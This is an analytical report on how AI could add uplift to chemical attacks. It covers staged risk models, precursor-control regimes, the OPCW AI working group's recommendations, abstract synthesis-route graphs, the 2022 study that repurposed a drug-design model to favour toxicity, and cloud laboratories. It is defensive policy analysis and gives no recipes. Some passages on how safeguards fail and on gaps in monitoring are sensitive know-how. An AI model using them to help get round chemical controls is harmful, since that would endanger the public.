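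The people AI encourages to try may be less capable than those who would have tried anyway. Suppose the original 200 attempts still have a 0.5% chance of success each, and AI leads to another 800 attempts with a 0.2% chance each. The average chance falls by almost half, to 0.26%, but the expected number of successful attacks rises from one to 2.6. A study that measured only how well people perform would miss this increase.

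Murray and colleagues expect more people to attempt an attack as success becomes more likely, but they don't include this link in their model. The link would be hard to estimate, since people act on what they believe their chances are. A chatbot could increase the number of attempts just by making a plot look easier than it is.

### How reliable the numbers are

Nobody has published well-supported numbers for every stage of a chemical attack, and the evidence for other threats is not much better. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber figures as illustrative. When they applied the same method to biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to set a numerical threshold.

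Murray and colleagues fill the gaps with expert judgement. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. To check whether reviewers were paying attention, the researchers altered three of the 12 probabilities they showed to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person in a field with many recorded attacks. An expert on chemical attacks has far fewer cases to draw on and might not notice a wrong number so easily.

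Errors in the estimates also multiply. If each of the four chances in the example could be half or twice the stated value, the overall chance could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 8%. The extremes require every estimate to be wrong in the same direction, so they are unlikely if the errors are independent. But experts who share a mistaken picture of attackers could easily be too optimistic or too pessimistic at every stage.

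Uplift is easier to estimate than the overall chance that an attack succeeds. If AI doubles the chance of success at one stage and doesn't affect the other stages, it doubles the overall chance, whatever the chances at those other stages. An experiment can therefore show that a model makes attacks more likely to succeed without showing how likely they were to succeed before. But to decide whether the increase is acceptable, a developer needs at least a rough estimate of the original chance and the number of attempts, because doubling a tiny risk may matter less than slightly increasing a large one.

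### Why safeguards need not cover every stage equally

Halving the chance at any stage halves the overall chance. In the example, reducing A from 0.5 to 0.25 is as useful as reducing C from 0.1 to 0.05. Defenders who can make a stage harder than it was before AI, for example by guarding a building, can therefore choose the stage where the same proportional reduction costs least and causes the least trouble for lawful users, even if attackers already find another stage harder.

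An AI developer has less choice, because refusing to answer can only take away the help its system would have given. The developer should therefore prioritise the stages where its system would provide the most uplift, and Murray and colleagues recommend using risk models to find them.

Suppose an AI system raises A to 0.9 and C to 0.2 in the same example, which brings the overall chance to 0.018. Blocking only the help with C lowers it to 0.009, blocking only the help with A lowers it to 0.010, and blocking both returns it to 0.005. If questions about A come mostly from students, while hardly anyone has a lawful reason to ask about C, the developer could reasonably answer questions about A and refuse those about C. Attacks would then still be 1.8 times as likely to succeed as they were without AI.

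Protecting only one stage would still be risky, because the developer may have misjudged where its system helps most, or the attacker may find another way to pass that stage. Protecting a second stage reduces these risks, but by how much depends on whether the two safeguards fail for the same reasons. Suppose an attacker needs help at two stages, and the filter at each misses one dangerous request in ten. The attacker gets past both filters once in a hundred tries if the failures are independent, but once in ten if the same trick defeats both, in which case the second filter adds nothing. A refusal by an AI system and an identity check by a chemical supplier are less likely to fail together, since a trick that works on a chatbot usually won't work on a sales clerk.

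## How precursor tracking works and what it can detect

A chemical supplier's identity check controls access to the material, so it can still work after every safeguard on information has failed. An attacker can read about chemistry in private but has to get a precursor from a seller, an employer or some other owner. A purchase usually leaves an order, a payment and a delivery record before any harm occurs. If police hear of it in time, they can prevent an attack.

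Larger plots tend to leave more records. If each purchase by an attacker independently has a 20% chance of prompting a report to the police, five purchases have a 67% chance of prompting at least one.

Purchases may matter most when the attacker works alone, because a lone attacker has no accomplices to message and a purchase may be one of the few outward signs of a plan. Lone actors and small cells have carried out most recent attacks in the EU, according to *ProtectEU* (2026), the European Commission's agenda for countering terrorism.

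### From a list to a police enquiry

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which controls explosives precursors, shows how tracking works from start to finish. Officials must first agree on which chemicals to watch. The Commission takes advice from a Standing Committee on Precursors of national officials and industry associations. Industry can tell officials who buys a chemical and why, though companies also have a commercial interest in keeping their products off the list.

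Next, regulators sort the list into tiers. The European Union uses two, restricted and reportable. Members of the public generally may not buy restricted precursors. They may buy reportable ones, but sellers have to watch for suspicious transactions in both tiers. The tier depends on how dangerous the chemical is if misused and how many people have a good reason to own it. Reporting may be the better choice for a chemical that millions of people use, because a ban would cause a great deal of trouble.

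Governments can allow exceptions to the ban by issuing licences. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) covers the 27 EU member states and Norway. It lists a prohibition for 17 of them and a licensing scheme for eight, but does not make clear which type of measure the other three have. Under a licensing scheme, an official examines the applicant before any sale, and can do so more carefully than a shop assistant.

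Sellers must then check who is buying and whether the purchase fits the customer's trade or stated use. A shop can only do this if it knows that a product falls under the rules, so the regulation also requires suppliers to pass that information down the supply chain and covers staff training.

A seller who finds a transaction suspicious must report it within 24 hours to a national contact point. Companies must also report significant disappearances and thefts. Most contact points are police units, and some take calls 24 hours a day. Germany has one in each of its 16 states.

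A report can help prevent harm only if someone follows it up. A shop sees only its own sales, but a contact point can connect reports from two towns or match a customer's name to an existing investigation. A report gives police a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove wrongdoing by itself. Many reports will have an innocent explanation, such as a customer who has taken up a new hobby and can't describe it well.

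The effectiveness of precursor tracking is hard to judge. The Commission names five places where terrorists used homemade explosives between 2015 and 2019: Paris, Brussels, Manchester, Parsons Green in London, and Lyon. All five attacks took place under an earlier and weaker EU regulation, so they show that its controls could fail but don't show how well the current ones work. Prevented attacks are also harder to count than successful ones, because a person who gives up after a shop refuses a sale may never appear in any statistics.

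The number of reports is also a poor measure. It could rise because more people are planning attacks or because sellers have become more alert. A useful evaluation would have to follow reports to their outcomes. The Commission set up a monitoring programme in 2020 and held a public consultation in 2025 for a formal evaluation. In February 2026 it said it was still reviewing the regulation.

### What each regime is for

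Four regimes come up often in discussions of chemical threats. They all use lists, but they watch different people.

| Regime | Purpose | Main duty | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention schedules | Stop states and industry from producing chemical weapons | States declare facilities and trade, and the OPCW inspects | Declarations that conflict with each other or with what inspectors find |
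| Australia Group | Stop exports from helping weapons programmes | Members require export licences | A doubtful recipient or use abroad |
| EU Regulation 2019/1148 | Keep explosives precursors from terrorists and criminals | Sellers check customers and report suspicions | A suspicious purchase, disappearance or theft |
| US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (ended in 2023) | Protect dangerous stocks from theft and attack | High-risk sites met security standards and vetted people with access | Weak security at a site, or a person with terrorist ties |

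The Convention's three schedules sort chemicals by danger and lawful use. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have little or no peaceful use and either have a history as weapons or are closely linked to chemicals that do. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some lawful uses, usually on a modest scale. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry produces in large quantities. Controls are strictest for Schedule 1 and lightest for Schedule 3, because strict controls on a common industrial chemical would burden thousands of ordinary factories.

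Declarations are most useful when somebody compares them. If one country declares exporting 100 containers of a scheduled chemical to a neighbour, and the neighbour declares importing only 80, someone may have diverted the other 20. But those containers may also have left in December and arrived in January, or a clerk may have typed the wrong number.

The OPCW working group found that the state of the records makes such comparisons difficult. Roughly 90 countries submit declarations, in six languages, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including handwriting. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. OPCW staff have to type in the non-standard ones, which takes time and introduces errors. The group therefore recommends an AI system to digitise declarations and extract the data for staff to check. Such a system might do more for detection than another reporting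 duty, because the OPCW can't yet fully use the information it already has.

The Australia Group, founded in 1985, is an informal arrangement among more than 40 members, who agree on common lists of chemicals and equipment and apply them through their own export licensing. Licensing officials consider who will receive the goods and what they will be used for. If one member refuses an export, the others consult it before approving essentially the same sale, so a buyer can't simply turn to a less careful country in the group. The arrangement isn't legally binding, and its effectiveness depends on how well each member runs its own licensing.

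Members also agree to control unlisted goods when an exporter knows, or a government warns, that they may be meant for weapons. Like the Convention's general purpose criterion, this rule is based on intended use.

### The American programme and its lapse

The United States used its facility programme, CFATS, mainly to protect sites that already held dangerous chemicals. The Department of Homeland Security created it in 2007. *Chemical Security* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the programme worked and what has happened since.

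In 2023 the United States had about 45,000 facilities with hazardous chemicals. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) classed about 3,200 of them, or 7%, as high-risk, mainly because of the quantities and concentrations they held. Those sites had to write security plans that met 18 standards and check people with access to restricted areas against the government's terrorist watchlist. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years.

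The programme's legal authority expired in July 2023, and Congress hasn't restored it. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported. CISA can no longer make a facility report its chemicals, carry out inspections or enforce a security plan, according to its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. It offers voluntary help through ChemLock instead.

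CISA officials and the industry representatives GAO interviewed regard the end of watchlist checks as the most significant security challenge left by the lapse. When the programme ended, the government was continuously vetting about 500,000 people for roughly $500,000 a year. Companies can't run these checks themselves because they have no access to the watchlist. GAO recommended in September 2026 that CISA offer voluntary vetting, but the Department of Homeland Security did not agree.

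CISA's active chemical security staff also fell from 214 in the 2024 fiscal year to 52 in the next, and the agency has cut most on-site assessments.

None of this proves that attacks have become more likely. CISA told GAO that it hasn't assessed how the lapse affected security, and GAO's evidence on that point consists mostly of statements from officials and companies. The companies' view deserves some weight because businesses don't often complain about losing a regulator. The evidence best supports the narrower conclusion that the government now knows less about where the most dangerous stocks are and how well their owners protect them. A threat model that still counts mandatory site security in the United States as a barrier is out of date.

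### Large trade and slow lists

Every regime has to find a few bad transactions among a very large number of legitimate ones. According to the Department of Homeland Security, chemicals go into 96% of the goods that American factories make. If a control holds up every legitimate order, businesses will press for exemptions and staff will start to treat the check as a formality, but a control that holds up very few orders will miss more of the bad ones. The tiers are a compromise between these two risks.

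Lists also change slowly, because officials must gather evidence, reach agreement and give sellers time to prepare. After the Paris attacks of November 2015 and the Brussels attacks of March 2016, the European Commission concluded that explosives precursors were still too easy to get (*Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209*, 2018). It proposed new rules in 2018. The EU adopted them in June 2019, more than three and a half years after the Paris attacks, and they did not apply until 2021.

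Adding a chemical to an existing list can be quicker than rewriting the law, and the 2019 regulation includes an urgency procedure, but someone still has to propose even small changes. A European Parliament summary of a review of the earlier regulation called for updating the list of reportable chemicals "as often as necessary" and for better sharing of reports that matter across borders. Treaties are even slower to change. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed on the first additions to its schedules in 2019, 22 years after it came into force.

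Changing a precursor list slowly has some advantages. Companies need to know what the law requires before they can train staff or change their ordering systems, and frequent changes would lead to more mistakes. Chemists also need some assurance that an ordinary order will not suddenly become an offence. A good system therefore needs a fairly stable list and a way to deal with worrying behaviour that the list does not cover.

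The EU plans a similar approach to drug precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. These chemicals fall under separate laws, but regulators face the same difficulty. In December 2025, the Commission proposed merging the two existing regulations into one that adapts more easily to changes in the drug market, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

Two European Parliament committees have since backed a version in which companies would also report suspicious transactions in unlisted chemicals, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade*. Countries could temporarily restrict a new substance that posed a serious or imminent threat, and the Commission would have three months to decide whether to act across the EU. Online marketplaces would have to check that sellers had the right authorisation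 before a listing appeared.

EU governments want an almost complete ban on chemicals that have no known lawful use beyond research and innovation, while those that industry trades widely would stay on the market under supervision, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Council backs targeting drug precursors in sweeping crackdown*. The Convention's schedules also apply the strictest rules to the chemicals that the fewest people need.

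### Warning signs before a purchase

All these regimes depend on a physical event, such as a sale, a shipment or a theft. But a person who plans to misuse a chemical may first ask a chatbot about it, or use specialised software to design a molecule or plan how to make it. The company that runs the system could notice days or months before any seller does.

The OPCW working group proposed in March 2026 that the organisation develop a shared list of indicators, so that national authorities can recognise the misuse of AI in chemistry. It suggested four categories:

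- **Chemicals without a legitimate context:** interest in scheduled, highly toxic or closely related new chemicals that has no apparent lawful purpose.
- **Unusual patterns of use:** repeated or escalating high-risk requests on chemical design platforms.
- **Hidden access:** anonymous or indirect access to a service for sensitive tasks.
- **Rapid development:** quick work on new precursors or intermediates with no clear commercial or research reason.

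The group wants experts from member countries to develop the list in workshops and keep revising it. Hotchkiss and Mousannif called the items on the list "early warning indicators" in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation of the report. The categories come from published analyses and draft guidance, including NIST's, so they are reasonable starting points for research, but they are not yet a tested way to find attackers.

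The group also counts accidents and ignorance as misuse. The same pattern of requests could come from a student who strays into dangerous chemistry or from a person planning a poisoning. Authorities will have to decide how to respond as well as what to look for, because the student may need only a call from a safety officer, but a planned poisoning requires a police visit.

Lawful chemists could easily show every one of these signs. A team developing an antidote has to study highly toxic chemicals. Requests become more specific as a project advances. A drug company may hide its identity from an outside service to protect a trade secret, and it may develop many new compounds quickly in search of a medicine.

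Suppose a chemistry platform has 100,000 users, ten of whom plan to cause harm. A warning sign appears in eight of those ten, but also in 1% of the lawful users. The platform would flag about 1,000 innocent people along with the eight, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

Requiring a second sign could help. If half of the eight flagged harmful users show it but only 5% of the flagged lawful users do, the platform is left with four harmful users and about 50 lawful ones. The share of correct flags rises to about one in 14, but the platform misses six of the ten people it wants to find. The improvement also depends on the two signs being unrelated among lawful users. If half of the flagged chemists work for companies that routinely hide their identity, about 500 lawful users still show both signs.

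A digital warning sign, such as a question to an AI model, comes earlier than a purchase but is usually weaker evidence of harmful intent. Asking about poisons takes almost no effort, and people do it because they have read a novel, heard the news or found an old tin in a shed, whereas buying a restricted chemical takes money, effort and often a false explanation. It makes sense for companies to respond to weak signs with mild measures, such as asking for an institutional affiliation or refusing one kind of help, and to report users to the police only when the evidence is stronger. Otherwise chemists may avoid useful tools, and the police may receive so many reports that they overlook the important ones.

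A list for national authorities also leaves open how the information would reach them, since the requests go to the company running the system. The EU's explosives rules require sellers to report suspicious transactions by a deadline and give them a telephone number to call, but the rules apply to people who supply chemicals, not to software that provides information about them. The OPCW can't impose such duties on AI companies, so its working group recommends talking to technology providers, including companies that run remotely operated laboratories, and encouraging them to check their users, learn the relevant control lists and set up ways to spot suspicious requests. This is worthwhile, but the companies most willing to take part may be those that already take the risk seriously.

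### What an AI developer can take from the lists

Control lists give an AI developer a good starting point because they record years of government work on which chemicals deserve attention, which a small company could not easily repeat. The tiers also help, because the developer can refuse more requests about chemicals with almost no peaceful use without inconveniencing many people. When a chemical is common in industry, the developer should expect most questions to come from workers, students and worried householders.

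However, the lists were never meant to control speech. A law can stop a shop from selling a chemical to the public without stopping a library from lending a book about it. If a developer used the lists to filter out every mention of these chemicals, its model would refuse to tell a factory worker how to respond to a spill, or an exporter which licence to apply for. These refusals could make people less safe and would make the rules harder to follow.

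Matching names also works poorly because a chemical can have many names. Aspirin, for example, is also called acetylsalicylic acid, and its name varies by language and brand. The OPCW working group reports the same problem with declarations, where countries may describe one compound in different ways. It recommends semantic search, which matches related meanings and can find a record even when the words differ.

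Semantic search is better at recognising which chemical a request is about, but a harmful request may not be about any particular chemical, such as one asking how to deceive a supplier about the purpose of an order.

A developer's policy should therefore depend on what the user wants to do as well as on which chemical is involved. The model should usually answer questions about hazards, law, storage and first aid, even for a listed chemical. It should not help users get any controlled material without the required checks. Harder cases fall between these two, and there the tier, the user's account and the pattern of earlier requests all matter. The developer would have to build classifiers that distinguish these requests and measure how often those classifiers are wrong.

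A developer can change its policy more quickly than governments can change a treaty. The OPCW working group recommends that the organisation use AI tools to anticipate dangerous chemicals that are not yet on any list. If the OPCW shared its conclusions with developers in confidence, they could adjust their safeguards within days, before governments updated the formal lists. But a collection of these conclusions would be dangerous if it leaked, so the OPCW would have to share them sparingly.

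## What synthesis-route analysis adds

Control lists name individual chemicals, but a chemist can often make the same product by several routes, so blocking one may leave others open. Analysts have to look at all the routes to judge which chemicals are worth watching, or how much an AI system that plans routes could help an attacker.

### Working backwards from a target

Chemists usually find routes by retrosynthesis, which means planning backwards from the target molecule to simpler starting materials. They work out what could turn into the target in a single step, then do the same for each of those substances until they reach materials that a supplier sells.

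The result is a branching graph. In this example the letters do not stand for real chemicals:

- To make the target T, a chemist needs A and B, or A and C, or D and E.
- To make A, which nobody sells, a chemist needs F and G, or F and H.
- Suppliers sell B, C, D, E, F, G and H.

The chemist needs only one of the alternatives separated by "or", but all of the inputs joined by "and". A chemist who can't get B can still make T from A and C, but D is useless without E.

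Multiplying the number of ways of getting each input in an alternative gives the routes through that alternative, and adding these across the alternatives gives the total. There are two ways of getting A and one way of getting each other input, so T has (2 × 1) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 5 complete routes.

Real graphs are much larger. If every molecule had ten possible final steps, and each step needed only one new input, planning five steps back would produce 100,000 sequences. No chemist could examine them all, so chemists rely on experience to ignore the unpromising ones. Planning software does something similar with reaction rules learned from experimental data, as the OPCW working group describes, and proposes complete multi-step routes.

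A proposed route is only a prediction. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of working as planned, and the steps fail independently, the whole route has about a 59% chance of working.

### Control points that many routes share

The five routes in the example start from different purchases. Four of them need F, and the fifth needs D and E.

| Chemical that nobody can buy | Routes blocked | Routes left |
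|---|---|---|
| F | 4 | 1 |
| B, C, G or H (any one) | 2 | 3 |
| D or E (either one) | 1 | 4 |

Officials could therefore close all five routes by controlling only F and D, whereas without F they would need at least three controls, such as B, C and D. A is also on four routes, but controlling its sale would achieve nothing because the chemist makes it rather than buying it. Controlling a shared chemical helps only if people have to get it from someone else.

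Counting routes treats them all as equally good, which they rarely are. The benefit of a control depends on how much worse the best remaining route is. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success by any route through F and a 2% chance by the route through D and E. A perfect control on F would cut the chance of success from 10% to 2% for an attacker who knows every route. But if the route through D and E also had a 10% chance, the attacker would switch to it, and controlling F alone would gain nothing.

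This also shows where a planning tool could provide uplift. Suppose officials control F perfectly, and half of all attackers know only the routes through F. Those attackers all fail and the other half succeed 2% of the time, so the overall success rate is 1%. If an AI system told everyone about the route through D and E, the rate would double to 2%. An equally good control on D would remove that uplift even if the AI system still described the route, so the best response to a worrying ability in a model may be to change a control list.

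A shared control point has drawbacks too. If F has thousands of lawful industrial buyers, checking all of them may cost more than watching two less common chemicals. And because all four routes depend on the same control, one careless seller of F can reopen them all.

### How defenders use route analysis

Synthesis-route analysis is most directly useful for reviewing control lists. The OPCW working group recommends that the organisation explore using planning tools to look for routes to chemical weapons that rely on chemicals outside the treaty's schedules. The results would have to stay confidential, but officials could use them to decide whether to add a chemical to the schedules, watch its trade more closely or accept the risk.

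The working group discussed other uses at its June 2025 meeting. According to OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025), route analysis could help inspectors prepare for visits and support research at OPCW-designated laboratories. Some platforms include information on whether a route would suit larger-scale production, which could help regulators focus on the most important routes.

But an analyst can work back from a target only if they know which molecule the attacker has in mind. Other software can propose relatives of known agents, but it tends to produce sets so large and vague that officials with limited staff can't tell which candidates deserve attention. The working group concluded that route software helps prevention only when someone already has good intelligence about particular compounds. Police and intelligence work therefore has to come first, and the software can make what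 that work finds more useful.

Route analysis can also support forensic attribution, which means working out where a chemical came from and who made it. An investigator who knows which route someone used has a better idea of what that person bought. The OPCW set up a separate working group on chemical forensics, which had met four times when OPCW (2025) reported on its progress.

Evaluators can use the graph to decide what to test. Because it shows where the routes meet, they can concentrate on whether a model helps someone get past the obstacle on which a control depends. Such help would be far more worrying than repeating a route from a standard textbook, even if the chemistry looked less impressive. The textbook route may save a student an afternoon without giving a determined attacker much. Evaluators can leave the most sensitive questions to specialists working in private.

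### The drug-discovery study of 2022

Much of the public concern about AI and chemical weapons goes back to a short paper by Fabio Urbina and three colleagues, *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). They took a commercial model that proposed molecules for new medicines and normally penalised toxicity, and made it favour toxicity instead.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, reports that in under six hours the model proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be toxic. They included known chemical warfare agents and new structures with even higher predicted toxicity. The researchers published the result as a warning and withheld the operational details.

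Nobody made or tested any of the new molecules, so the study did not show that they were as toxic as the model predicted or that anyone could make them. In terms of the graph, the model proposed thousands of new targets but no routes below them. Some may have no practical route, and others may need materials that the attacker can't get or skills that the attacker doesn't have.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that the danger lies in how easily someone could redirect the model, whether or not these particular molecules were toxic. That is right about whether a danger exists, but the size of the danger depends on how often the predictions are correct. If most of them are wrong, an attacker has to use labour and materials to make and test many useless molecules before finding a harmful one.

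In 2025, the OPCW group similarly described laboratory testing as a bottleneck for AI-designed molecules and a possible place for monitoring. Software can produce candidates far faster than a laboratory can test them.

The study is also weaker evidence about novices than its fame suggests. Novices who want to poison people do not usually fail for lack of a new molecule, since older ones are well known. New molecules would matter more to a state or a well-funded team trying to avoid detection or defeat existing defences, which could also afford to test them. The result therefore belongs in threat models for advanced attackers, at the stage of choosing an agent.

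### What planning tools can do

Route planning deals with a later stage than the 2022 study did, when the user already has a target and wants to know how to make it. The OPCW working group found in March 2026 that AI tools can help users find routes and choose among the options at each step. It concluded that the tools can lower the technical barriers to planning and shorten the time it takes to find a workable route.

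The group was more reserved in its earlier review of public tools. In 2025 it looked at several and found that they typically pointed users to routes already published in the literature. OPCW reported that finding a new route to a complex molecule took more sophisticated software, and that judging whether the route would work still took deep human expertise.

These findings fit together if the main benefit is speed. An experienced chemist could find a published route without AI, so the tool mostly saves them time. Someone who can't search the technical literature gains more, but is also less able to recognise a bad answer. The tool may therefore give the most uplift to people between these two levels, who know enough chemistry to judge a route but not enough to find it quickly.

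The review of public tools dates from June 2025, and its findings may not hold for newer systems. The 2026 report says that AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, can now coordinate design, evaluation and optimisation. An agent that tries several approaches and discards the failures could do some of the work that still fell to human experts in the 2025 review, though a bad score from another program is not the same as a failure in a laboratory.

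How a supplier provides its software also affects what anyone can do about misuse. Some companies run planning services on their own servers, where they can check users and keep records. Others sell software for use inside a customer's company. People can download open-source tools and run them privately, so nobody else sees their requests. As with open-weight models, safeguards at the supplier do little about copies that people already have, so controls on materials matter more in those cases.

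The working group recommends that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of companies and platforms that offer such tools, with particular attention to those that the public can use without verification. The list would show which suppliers already have safeguards and which officials should talk to first, but it would not be an endorsement. It would need regular updates because the market is changing rapidly, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025).

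### Cloud and self-driving laboratories

A planned route still has to be carried out, and two kinds of automated laboratory could change who does that work. In a cloud laboratory, customers design experiments on their own computers and the company's robots perform them. In a self-driving laboratory, an AI system also chooses the next experiment based on earlier results. Some people use the terms interchangeably, and a single laboratory can be both, but the difference matters for a threat model because a cloud laboratory gives a person access to equipment, while a self-driving one takes over some of the decisions a chemist would otherwise make.

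*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how a customer uses a cloud laboratory. The customer usually creates an account with personal details, an affiliation and a means of payment, then specifies the experiment in the company's software. The materials may come from the customer or the laboratory. Many laboratories let customers see data almost as it arrives and adjust the work. At the end the customer receives the results and sometimes a physical product.

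These services have lawful uses. A small company can run experiments on equipment it could not afford to buy, and another researcher can repeat the work exactly because the instructions are in code.

There are still few cloud laboratories. In an April 2025 paper, summarised on RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* page, Jeffrey Lee and colleagues at RAND identified 15 organisations that run them. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes a much larger figure and warns that exaggerating the risk could alienate people whose help biosecurity needs. The count depends partly on the definition. The US government's definition, which the post quotes, requires a diverse range of abilities as well as remote operation, so an automated facility that performs one kind of test would not qualify. The OPCW group also notes that public information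 about the number of cloud laboratories is limited, so the figure of 15 is best read as the result of one search in early 2025.

Self-driving laboratories are mostly research facilities. In September 2025, members of the OPCW group agreed that work with toxic chemicals still required human expertise because of cost, safety and the difficulty of scaling up, which limited the immediate risk of misuse. Six months later, the group's final report put more emphasis on where the technology was heading, describing how standard, modular equipment was replacing custom-built systems and how commercial platforms were making automated laboratories easier to run.

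The September judgement should carry more weight in an estimate of present risk, because it concerns what these laboratories can do with toxic chemicals now. The final report is a better guide to what officials should prepare for. It recommends that the OPCW formally monitor automated laboratories, meet their leading developers, carry out regular technical assessments and run exercises based on realistic uses. It also advises the organisation to build enough expertise to judge what it sees. Without that expertise, officials would have to rely on developers' descriptions of the risks.

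### Why purchase records reveal less

Precursor controls work partly because an attacker has to buy materials, but a cloud laboratory may buy them on the attacker's behalf. If a laboratory serves 200 customers and places 1,000 orders a month, its suppliers see a respectable business ordering ordinary laboratory materials and don't know which customer needs which chemical. The suppliers can vet the laboratory perfectly and still learn nothing about the person who designed the experiment.

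Export officials face a similar problem. They are used to inspecting goods at a border, but much of a cloud laboratory's work crosses borders as data. Brockmann and colleagues point out that governments disagree about whether letting a foreign customer use software on a company's server counts as an export. Where the law clearly covers the data, deciding whether particular results contain controlled information can still be difficult, even for a specialist.

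The laboratory company now holds the evidence instead. It knows who the customer is, what they asked for, which materials the robots used and what happened. No chemical supplier sees all of that. In the terms of the earlier graph, a cloud laboratory is a shared control point, because many possible projects have to pass through it. Fifteen organisations are also few enough for officials to contact them all. Remote execution therefore weakens monitoring based on purchases, but it could strengthen monitoring overall if the companies cooperate.

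The OPCW group and SIPRI's researchers propose several ways to do that. The first is for companies to verify a customer's identity and, where appropriate, their affiliation and purpose before offering advanced services. This should deter some individuals who have no good explanation for what they want. Brockmann and colleagues question how far a company can check an affiliation, and they expect verification to hinder non-state actors more than states, which can use real institutions.

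Companies can also screen requests, and some cloud laboratories already screen the experiments that customers submit. A known dangerous chemical is fairly easy to recognise, but a company has few warning signs when an experiment involves something new. Someone also has to investigate the requests that screening software flags, and a start-up with 12 employees may not have anyone with the knowledge to do it.

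The OPCW group suggests similar filters for planning software, along with tests before release of whether a model could significantly help with a serious attack. It takes the idea of these "red-flag" tests from work on biological AI models and says only that a similar approach may be relevant to chemistry.

Logging is easier, because an automated laboratory cannot run without recording its instructions. Investigators can later use these records to reconstruct what happened in far more detail than a chemist's notebook would allow. But a log can prevent misuse only if somebody reads it in time. It also may not prove a crime, since many countries punish export violations only if prosecutors can show intent, and a record of a robot's movements is weak evidence of intent.

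Outreach to companies may be the best place to start, although most lists put it last. A company that doesn't know the Chemical Weapons Convention concerns it won't verify, screen or review anything because of it. Brockmann and colleagues report that young companies often know little about export controls and have few staff to deal with them. They cite a 2014 Canadian evaluation that found raising awareness was a more cost-effective way of getting organisations to comply with biosecurity rules. Outreach also has a legal benefit, because a company that has discussed its duties with officials can't easily claim later that it didn't know about those duties.

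Governments could make this easier by writing better guidance. The EU and two export control groups, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, have published advice on how companies should organise their compliance. As of May 2025, the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons, had not done so.

The OPCW group also recommends partnerships with AI developers, chemists, scientific publishers and journals, so that developers learn about the Convention before they release a product. Publishers could ask about possible misuse when researchers submit a paper, but they can't do much about tools that companies never describe in a journal.

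### How much practical skill still matters

Whether AI greatly increases the chemical threat depends largely on how much tacit knowledge an attacker still needs. If AI can replace that knowledge, many more people could carry out a difficult synthesis route. Otherwise, better plans will mostly help people who already have laboratory experience.

The OPCW group thinks AI may weaken this barrier. It cites research suggesting that automation may "deskill" complex tasks, so that people with less training can perform them.

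Brent and McKelvey go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), arguing that safety assessments are flawed if they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. The paper is mainly about biology, but one of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive.

The Norwegian case shows that determined people can sometimes acquire the skill they need, which is a good reason not to assume that the need for tacit knowledge will keep the public safe. It doesn't show how often they succeed, because people who try and give up rarely become case studies. It is also a poor measure of AI uplift, because the man did this before modern chatbots existed. If lack of practical skill was never much of a barrier for people like him, an AI system that supplies the skill helps them less than it seems to.

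The limits of automated laboratories are evidence on the other side. According to Brockmann and colleagues, customers still need laboratory experience to set sensible objectives, improve an experiment and anticipate where it will fail. A chemist at the bench can also notice a mistake earlier than someone monitoring data remotely, and the robots can't yet perform every technique. AI tools for chemistry are further limited because researchers publish their successes far more often than their failures, so models trained on published work get relatively few examples of the mistakes from which a human chemist learns.

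In September 2025, the OPCW group heard about a middle case, a drug manufacturer's system that guides staff, including non-experts, through chemical work step by step. The OPCW reported that members of the group discussed whether someone could misuse this kind of guidance. They noted that it made synthesis more approachable but that the initial design and formulation still required expertise. A non-expert can follow such a system because specialist colleagues have already solved the difficult problems and prepared the workplace, whereas an attacker working alone has no such colleagues.

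The evidence suggests that AI is reducing the need for planning skill faster than the need for laboratory skill. Automated laboratories can also reduce the need for laboratory skill, but mostly inside facilities where a company can see the work. The most worrying combination would be good planning, reliable practical guidance and equipment that nobody else supervises. Brockmann and colleagues think it highly unlikely that anyone could use a cloud laboratory for military-scale production undetected, so they expect any misuse to be mostly limited to development and testing.

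AI agents could change this balance if they learn to use specialised scientific software for people who can't. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that language-model agents could perform the initial interactions with biological design tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. They called for targeted tests of whether agents can also produce designs. Similarly, in chemistry, an agent that can open a planning program and enter a target spares its user from learning the software, but an untrained user also needs the agent to recognise when the program's answer is wrong.

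## Weaponisation as a separate stage, and what past cases show

Analysts treat weaponisation as a separate stage because a group can obtain a harmful material and never turn it into a weapon. An analyst who counts possession as success will therefore overestimate what small groups can do. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, think the distinction matters less for states, because a government that makes such a material usually develops the means of delivering it at the same time.

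The label also helps analysts decide which stage a piece of evidence belongs to and who is likely to find it. A drum missing from a warehouse is evidence about acquisition, and the warehouse's owner will probably notice first. A drawing of a device is evidence about weaponisation, and police may not find it until they search a house.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers empty munitions, so a government can't claim to have no chemical weapons by storing them separately from its chemicals. Likewise, under Article II in the OPCW's text, a "chemical weapons production facility" can be a place that only fills weapons with chemicals made elsewhere.

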